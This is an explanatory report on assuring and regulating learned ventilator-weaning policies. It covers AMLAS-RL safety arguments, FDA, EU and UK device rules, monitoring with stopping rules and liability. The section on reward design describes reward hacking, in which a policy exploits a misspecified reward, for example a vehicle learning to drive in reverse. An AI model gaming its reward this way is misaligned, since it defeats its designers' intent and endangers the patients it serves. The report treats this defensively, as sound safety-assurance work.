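The phases in the 2022 argument resemble those of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a York method for building a safety argument alongside a model. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. AMLAS was designed for models that learn from labelled examples, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

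They demonstrate it on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. The vehicle should spend little time in eight unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. Its reward increases as it approaches the goal, and it loses 0.1 for each time step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The developers ran their own tests, then a separate team ran tests that the developers had not seen in advance. The second row gives averages per mission.

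| Requirement | Developers' tests (1,000) | Independent random tests (500) | Independent tests starting near the obstacle (250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spends at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three requirements in ordinary tests but failed two when it started close to the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise revising the training and test plans. Random tests rarely produce these difficult starting positions, just as a random sample of ventilated patients contains few who barely pass a spontaneous breathing trial and have a weak cough.

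The example also shows how easily a test can be too weak. The requirement limits unsafe time on each mission, but the test results are averages. If 90% of missions took five unsafe steps and 10% took 115, the average would be 16, and one mission in ten would far exceed the limit. With 1,000 trials, the margin of error on 60.2% is about ±3 percentage points, so the true rate could well be below 60%. The formulas for an additional mathematical check also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as printed they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. This is probably a misprint, since the reported results make sense, but a safety reviewer has to look for such errors.

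AMLAS-RL would add five groups of claims to the York argument, the first of which concerns the reward. Imrie and colleagues want developers to record the reward function and look for reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a misspecified reward. Their example is a vehicle that learns to drive in reverse, which could damage its load. For weaning, the developers would have to show that no sequence involving a failed extubation can score higher than waiting and extubating successfully, and that the policy does not earn a higher reward by shortening ventilation while increasing deaths.

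Adequate data coverage is harder to achieve for weaning than for the vehicle. A simulated vehicle can visit any position as often as its designers like, so AMLAS-RL calls for a training plan that encourages exploration. An offline learner cannot explore, so its developers would instead have to show, for each kind of recommendation, how many similar patients received that treatment. They would also have to make the policy withhold advice where there were too few.

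Policy testing should include whole courses of treatment, because a series of reductions in support can exhaust a patient even if each is harmless on its own. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains that a measured error rate alone is rarely convincing, because the test cases have to resemble the patients the system will be used on and a lower permitted error rate requires a more precise estimate. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 extubation recommendations is dangerous, a team would need about 3,000 independent cases with no dangerous recommendations. The York model's 231 test admissions could at best have shown a rate below 1.3%.

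Burton expresses a safety requirement as a contract: whenever the input satisfies certain assumptions, the output must satisfy certain guarantees. This helps to separate the claims that need large samples from those that do not. A few lines of ordinary code can enforce the guarantee "no extubation advice without a passed SBT" for every input. The claim that "unready patients are rarely called ready" depends on patient outcomes, so it can only be supported with data from a large sample of patients.

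The claim about fallback covers what happens when the policy reaches its limits. Imrie and colleagues suggest overriding a dangerous action with a predefined safe one. Habli and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in aviation, where a monitor switches from the AI component to a simpler conventional one if performance drops. They also point out that a monitor often has no correct answer to compare the output with while the system is running. A weaning monitor can detect a missing blood gas or an unusual patient at once, but it cannot check whether a plausible recommendation is right.

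Monitoring after installation would reveal some of those errors. AMLAS-RL requires a log of erroneous behaviour that covers the sequence of events before each failure. For weaning, a reintubation would trigger a log entry containing the recommendations from the preceding days and how staff responded to them. An unnecessary delay would not trigger an entry, so the unit would also have to review a sample of patients who stayed on the ventilator.

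### An argument for a learned weaning policy

All these claims concern the policy, but Habli and colleagues place the model's argument inside two wider ones. The system argument covers the ward, the staff and the equipment, and the ethical argument covers who benefits and who bears the risk. Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024) describe the difference as a shift from asking whether an AI is safe to asking whether its use is safe. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, written to accompany AMLAS, likewise treats a clinical pathway as a combination of technology, professionals and information.

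Habli and colleagues show why this matters with an example from intensive care. Hospital procedure requires a written prescription before a nurse starts an infusion, but in an emergency nurses sometimes start on a doctor's spoken order, and the doctor writes the prescription afterwards. Software that required the prescription first would block this sensible adjustment. A weaning adviser that requires staff to enter cough strength before it shows anything could cause a similar problem on a busy night.

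A full argument for a learned weaning policy could have the following structure. The indented lines give the evidence that exists today.

- Using the policy to advise on weaning in this unit is at least as safe as the unit's present care.
  - The safety requirements cover the hazards and have numerical limits.
    - The sepsis work shows that the method can find faults in a learned policy. None of the weaning policies described so far came with such a list.
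  - The reward ranks patients' courses as the unit's clinicians would.
    - Anyone can check a formula for loops and bad exchanges by arithmetic, and the 2017 formula allows a failed extubation to earn points. VentPilot's developers used doctors' preferences, but for ventilator settings.
  - The records support the policy's recommendations.
    - Researchers have measured coverage, and it was poor for the 2019 weaning policies.
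    - The 2017 and 2019 policies and the York model all left out patients who died in hospital, and cough strength is not among their inputs.
  - The policy passes demanding tests that its developers have not seen.
    - Ventilator-setting policies have had tests at a second hospital and on simulated patients. No comparable test exists for extubation advice from a learned policy.
  - When the policy reaches its limits, care continues safely without it.
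    - Software tests could establish that the advice disappears when it should. Trials support weaning protocols as the routine to fall back on, but nobody has shown that staff keep up the daily screen once an adviser is in place.
  - Clinicians catch most of the remaining dangerous advice.
    - Doctors in a simulated ward stopped most of the extreme drug doses. There is no such experiment with extubation advice.
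  - Benefits and risks are fairly distributed among patients.
    - Oximeter studies show a likely source of unequal risk. No published test compares a weaning policy's errors by measured skin tone.
  - The unit will notice if the policy's performance declines.
    - IntelliLung's silent study is collecting live data on ventilator settings. It cannot yet show how an extubation policy ages.
  - Patients do at least as well with the advice as without it.
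    - No learned weaning policy has completed a randomised trial.

Some claims matter more than others. A wrong reward also undermines the claims about data and testing, and those two share a weakness if both rely on the Boston records. A developer could support the fallback claim within weeks using ordinary software tests. Fixed limits on what the policy may recommend would also make some other claims easier to support, because the policy would have fewer ways to do harm.

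Completing every branch of the argument would not guarantee safety either. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics who find no robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, the official review warned that a safety case can become a paper exercise. The York argument avoids one form of this by marking its gaps with diamonds. A manufacturer that has already spent millions on a product has a stronger incentive to leave the diamonds out, so someone outside the company should be able to challenge its argument.

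Habli and colleagues also want a safety case to change as evidence arrives, and they call for worked examples on real systems. For weaning, the published argument is still the partial one from 2022. York's more recent work includes the Safe Clinical AI Lab, an online resource for clinicians that Habli, Jia, Lawton and Mark Sujan developed. The lab focuses on how staff and AI tools work together, according to the University of York's *New healthcare platform launched to bridge gap between AI research* (2025).

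A unit could start collecting the missing evidence by building on Lawton's own practice. Every few weeks, he tries an automated weaning system at his hospital. He has never left it running for more than four hours, because it eventually does something he cannot make sense of and he turns it off. If he and his colleagues recorded the patient's condition, the system's action and their reason for stopping each time, they would have the start of the log needed for AMLAS-RL. Two independent specialists could then judge which actions were dangerous and which were merely unfamiliar.

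## What medical device law would require of a learned weaning policy

To sell a learned weaning policy, a manufacturer would have to meet device regulators' requirements, which depend on what the product does. A hypothetical policy could take two forms. The first is the adviser from the hazard analysis, which suggests spontaneous breathing trials, assessments for extubation and small changes in sedation. In the second, the same policy also runs inside the ventilator, where it adjusts pressure support and carries out the breathing trials by itself. In both forms, a clinician decides whether to extubate.

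### The American test for advice that is not a device

In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so it needs no review by the FDA. The software must meet four conditions. The FDA explains how it interprets them in guidance of 29 January 2026, which is not binding but is the best guide to how the agency would treat the adviser:

| Condition | The weaning adviser |
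|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from monitoring equipment | Fails if it reads repeated values from the ventilator or oximeter |
| It works on ordinary medical information, such as a single laboratory result | Fails for the same reason |
| It supports a professional's judgment and does not give a specific directive | "Extubate now" probably fails; a list of options could pass |
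| The professional can review the basis of the advice and need not rely mainly on it | Fails if the decision is urgent or nobody can explain the advice |

The software is a device if it fails any one of the four conditions. The FDA's closest example to a weaning policy is a program that fails all four. It analyses hourly oximeter and heart-rate readings from a patient's record and alerts staff to deterioration. A weaning policy would use the same readings and several more.

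A simpler product might not need FDA review. The FDA does not require review of a program that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and offers several options for intravenous fluids. By analogy, a tool that compared one set of charted values a day with published readiness criteria and listed possible next steps would have a fair chance of the same treatment. However, that tool would be an electronic checklist rather than a learned policy.

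Urgency matters because the FDA thinks a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. A manufacturer could argue that extubation is rarely urgent. If the man with pneumonia passes his SBT at 9 a.m., the doctor can spend half an hour deciding whether to extubate him. The argument is much weaker for advice to stop the SBT because he is tiring.

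An opaque model does not automatically fail the fourth condition. The FDA asks for a plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation results, and for the relevant facts about each patient, including missing values. In another FDA example, a program trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails because its users cannot see which inputs it used, whether the validation data were independent, or which variables influenced the recommendation. The maker of a neural weaning policy could publish the inputs and the source of the validation data, but showing which variables influenced a recommendation is difficult. The York network's feature ranking looked clinically sensible, yet the network could still classify a patient on pure oxygen as ready for extubation. Urgent advice from such a model would therefore probably fail the condition, both because it is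 urgent and because users could not see what influenced it.

The FDA bases its reasoning partly on automation bias, which it expects to increase when users are short of time. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, criticises the agency for citing only one source on this, from 2004. More recent evidence exists, but it doesn't establish whether time pressure makes the bias worse. The doctors in the simulated ward at Imperial College let some unsafe doses through without any time pressure, and nobody has repeated that experiment with time pressure added.

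As a device, the adviser would need FDA authorisation before sale. The quickest common route, 510(k), requires a similar device already on the market. A learned weaning adviser has no obvious predecessor, so its maker would more likely need the De Novo route for new kinds of device, or premarket approval if the FDA judged the risk high.

### Closed-loop control

A weaning policy that controls the ventilator directly is clearly a medical device. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives ventilators that adjust their own oxygen or PEEP as an example of the technology it covers. The agency recommends limits on how much and how fast the machine can change treatment, clear conditions for starting and ending automatic control, and a log of every adjustment and clinician intervention.

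It also recommends a fallback mode, which the machine enters when it detects a fault. SmartCare keeps the last settings if something interrupts a session. That could be a poor choice for a learned policy. If a sensor fails just after the policy has cut the man's support from 10 to 8 cmH2O, staying at 8 might exhaust him, and returning to the last pressure he had tolerated for an hour would be safer. The designers also have to allow for the time a nurse needs to reach the bed.

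A closed loop can hide a patient's deterioration by compensating for it. Suppose mucus slowly narrows the man's tube overnight and the policy raises his support from 8 to 14 cmH2O. His breathing rate stays normal, so the monitor's alarm doesn't sound. Without the automatic control, he would have started breathing fast and a nurse would have come. The FDA therefore wants the machine to display past as well as current treatment, with alarms where necessary. For weaning, this means an alarm that sounds when support rises steadily, even if the vital signs look good.

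How often a device adjusts treatment needs its own evidence. The FDA describes a case in which researchers tested a rule with hourly adjustments and a manufacturer then runs it more often. It asks the manufacturer to examine how the faster rate affects safety. The same reasoning applies to a learned policy such as IntelliLung's. Its training data have one-hour steps, so a ventilator that ran the policy every minute would act 60 times as often as the data can support.

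The FDA says its guidance gives no specific recommendations on machine learning, and it invites manufacturers to discuss their test plans with it first. It does ask for a description of the model, its training and how well the patients in the data represent the intended patients. Simulated patients can supply part of the evidence. The maker of a learned closed-loop system would have to negotiate the rest with the FDA, since there is no public list of tests to pass.

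### Changing the model after approval

Patients, ventilators and clinical practice change, so a manufacturer will want to retrain its policy. A change that could significantly affect safety normally needs a new submission to the FDA. The exception, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, is a change covered by a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorises together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe each change, the method for developing and testing it, and its likely impact.

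One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that recommends ventilator settings. Its maker plans to adapt it to individual hospitals and to retrain it for patients with a particular condition, for whom there were too few data at first. If the retrained model passes the planned tests, which include patient outcomes and adverse events, the maker can release it without a new submission. But if the maker has to judge the model against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, the maker needs a new submission, even though the change to the model was in the plan.

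A plan for the weaning adviser could cover retraining on more patients of the same kind to reduce false warnings. It could not cover a move from advice to closed-loop control, because planned changes must stay within the device's intended use. New reward weights are a harder case, because they set the trade-off between reintubations and days on the ventilator, and no accuracy test can show whether that trade-off is right. Treating a change in the weights as a new clinical decision and submitting it for review would be safer.

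Retraining after launch is also hard to evaluate, because doctors who follow the adviser produce records that match its advice. A retrained policy can then fit the new records better without helping any patient, so the acceptance tests should measure reintubations and days on the ventilator, not agreement with the records. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has criteria for returning to the previous version. Few companies have experience with any of this. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that most makers of AI devices do not use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs).

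### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no exemption for treatment advice that a doctor can check. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa at least, in class IIb if a decision could cause serious deterioration in the patient's health, and in class III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Read literally, the rule puts extubation advice in class III. European guidance on the rule is somewhat more lenient for software that guides care without determining it, so a manufacturer could argue for IIb. That argument is harder to make for the closed-loop version, because Rule 22 assigns class III to treatment devices whose built-in diagnostic function largely determines the patient's care, and lists closed-loop systems as an example.

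Both versions would need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. That requirement also makes them high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. The Act adds duties that bear directly on the faults of existing weaning policies:

- The training data must be representative of the intended patients. Records that leave out everyone who died in hospital would be hard to defend.
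- The system must log its operation, and hospitals must generally keep the logs for at least six months.
- Its design must let people oversee it effectively and stay aware of automation bias, and the hospital must assign the task to staff with the right training.
- The manufacturer must document the system's accuracy and robustness and keep monitoring them.

As in the United States, changes that a manufacturer defines in advance do not count as substantial modifications. SmartCare would probably fall outside the Act because people wrote all its rules.

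These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2028 for the rest, which include medical devices. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Until then, the device regulation applies alone.

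The delay may not reduce the compliance work much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes mostly cosmetic. But Wery (2026), in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*, lists the removal of double regulation among the contents of the political agreement. A company developing a weaning policy should check which duties the device assessment will cover before it prepares two sets of documentation.

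### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, which follow an older European system. (Northern Ireland applies the EU's device regulation.) The closed-loop version would probably be class IIb, like the ventilator it controls. The advisory version's class is less certain. It could be IIb if the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regarded it as monitoring vital functions in a patient in danger, but the old rules put much other software in class I, where manufacturers largely certify themselves. The MHRA has said it intends to raise the classes of such software. An NHS hospital would need the safety files under DCB0129 and DCB0160 in either case.

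The MHRA, Britain's medical device regulator, is still working out how to regulate AI. It set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* describes an October 2026 conference where British and American officials discussed frameworks that are still being developed. These are for generative AI, which produces text or images, so they may not apply to a weaning policy.

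The MHRA's AI Airlock, which began in 2024, is more relevant. It is a regulatory sandbox where manufacturers, regulators and the NHS use real products to work out what evidence a difficult kind of AI should need. Taking part does not amount to market approval. One of the five pilot projects examined a service for detecting when an AI tool's performance changes in a hospital. A company developing a weaning policy could use a similar project to ask how to count missed readiness, which no existing incident form records.

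### A monitoring plan with stopping rules

Device makers in the EU, Great Britain and the United States must investigate and report serious incidents. The usual limit is 15 days in the EU and Great Britain and 30 days in the United States, with shorter limits for the most serious cases. Reports of single incidents work well for equipment failures, such as a ventilator catching fire, but poorly for weaning. Some extubations fail after excellent care, so a single reintubation doesn't show that the advice was bad, and someone has to count the failures. The EU's device rules also require reports of statistically significant rises in less serious incidents, which comes closer to the monitoring needed for weaning.

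The FDA has not settled how makers of AI devices should measure performance. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the agency has asked the public which measures, time frames and data sources to use. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life, but MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that it had not been finalized. AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the fiscal year that began in October, according to Taylor.

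A hospital does not have to wait for it. The plan below is an invented example for a unit that performs 400 extubations a year on the adviser's advice and has a usual reintubation rate of 14% within 72 hours.

| What to count | Period | Review if | Suspend if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reintubations within 72 hours | Each 100 advised extubations | 20 or more | 24 or more |
| Extubation advice that a fixed rule should have blocked | Continuously | – | Any case |
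| Patients who pass the daily screen but get no SBT advice that day | Monthly | Over 10% | Over 25% |
| Daily screens that staff complete | Monthly | Under 95% | Under 80% |
| "Ready" advice when a blood sample shows low oxygen, by skin tone | Every six months | Rate in one group twice the other's | Two specialists confirm a pattern |

The first row comes from the binomial distribution. At the usual rate, the unit expects 14 reintubations in each block of 100 extubations. Chance alone would produce 20 or more in about 6% of blocks and 24 or more in about 0.5%, so the unit would suspend a harmless adviser roughly once in 50 years of use. If the true rate doubled to 28%, the unit would suspend the adviser in 84% of blocks. A rise to 20% is much harder to detect. The unit would start a review in 54% of blocks but suspend the adviser in only 19%.

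Staff should suspend the adviser at the 24th reintubation without waiting for the block to end. At the doubled rate, they would reach that number after about 86 extubations, or 11 weeks, and about 12 more patients than usual would have been reintubated. Five such units pooling their counts would reach 24 in just over two weeks. Sicker patients in winter could also trigger the rule, so the reviewers should compare the unit with similar ones that do not use the adviser. They can do this while the adviser is switched off.

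One named clinician should have the power to suspend the adviser without asking the manufacturer or the hospital's managers. The display then shows no advice, and staff continue the daily screen. In the closed-loop version, staff go back to setting the pressure themselves, so the unit has to keep enough people who are used to doing it. The FDA lists loss of skill among the risks of such devices.

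### Earning autonomy in stages

Monitoring results could also justify more independence. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October, in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The article reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

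If 100 prescriptions contain no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 without one, it could be as high as 0.6% (both figures are the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals). Those rates may be tolerable for a short list of creams and gels that patients can stop using, but a 0.6% rate of dangerous extubation advice would affect six in every 1,000 patients. Acne patients can also see whether the treatment works and complain if it stings, whereas a sedated patient cannot report having been ready to breathe unaided the day before.

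A weaning policy could gain autonomy one action at a time. It might first run silently, then advise, then lower pressure support by 2 cmH2O after a nurse confirms, and finally make those changes alone within fixed limits. Each step should depend on patients' outcomes as well as the number of patients.

In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) considered ranking generative AI devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this idea. The discussion paper does not cover learned weaning policies, but the two scales fit them well. Small pressure changes could become automatic, but a human should still decide whether to extubate, however good the policy's record looks.

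### Who answers for the decision

Suppose the adviser suggests extubating the man with pneumonia, the doctor agrees, and mucus blocks his airway that evening. Courts generally ask whether the doctor took reasonable care, so following the advice is no defence if a careful colleague would have checked the patient's cough. The hospital may be liable for the doctor's mistake as the doctor's employer, and for its own mistake if it changed the warning threshold to free beds. The manufacturer may be liable if the software was defective, for example if it showed the advice even though the required cough entry was missing. More than one of them can be liable.

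Overriding the advice is not negligent in itself, but the legal risk depends on which advice the doctor overrides. If the doctor extubates a patient despite a warning and the extubation fails, the log contains the warning and its time. If the doctor ignores advice that a patient is ready and the patient develops pneumonia four days later, the family would struggle to prove that the delay caused it. A doctor who fears a lawsuit therefore has a reason to follow warnings and disregard advice to extubate, which would keep patients on the ventilator longer.

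In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors in invented cases, as jurors would. Doctors who accepted AI advice to give standard care faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When the AI advised departing from standard care, rejecting the advice gave no similar protection. If real juries judge the same way, doctors would be safest accepting a suggested SBT after a passed screen, but refusing an unusual suggestion might not protect them.

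Tom Lawton, the intensive care consultant from the York project, and colleagues argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024) that this arrangement is unfair, because a clinician who can only accept or reject a recommendation takes the blame for the software's errors even with little chance of detecting them. Product law sometimes makes this worse. In the United States, full premarket approval shields manufacturers from many claims under state law, and in Britain it is unsettled whether software alone counts as a product under the 1987 liability act. By contrast, the EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly includes software and eases the burden of proof in technically complex cases.

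But the clinician is often the only person who can notice that the man cannot cough, and a doctor who bears no responsibility has less reason to look. The doctor's financial burden is also smaller than the argument may suggest, because an NHS hospital normally pays compensation for its employees' negligence. The doctor can still face an investigation and a hearing before the professional regulator.

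It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for what it controls. The doctor can be responsible for the bedside check, the hospital for staffing and thresholds, and the manufacturer for advice that was wrong even though every input was right. With closed-loop control, nobody approves the individual pressure changes, so the manufacturer should bear more of the responsibility, but clinicians should still be responsible for starting it in an unsuitable patient or ignoring an alarm. A hospital can write this division into the purchase contract and require the manufacturer to cover claims when staff completed every check and the advice was still wrong.
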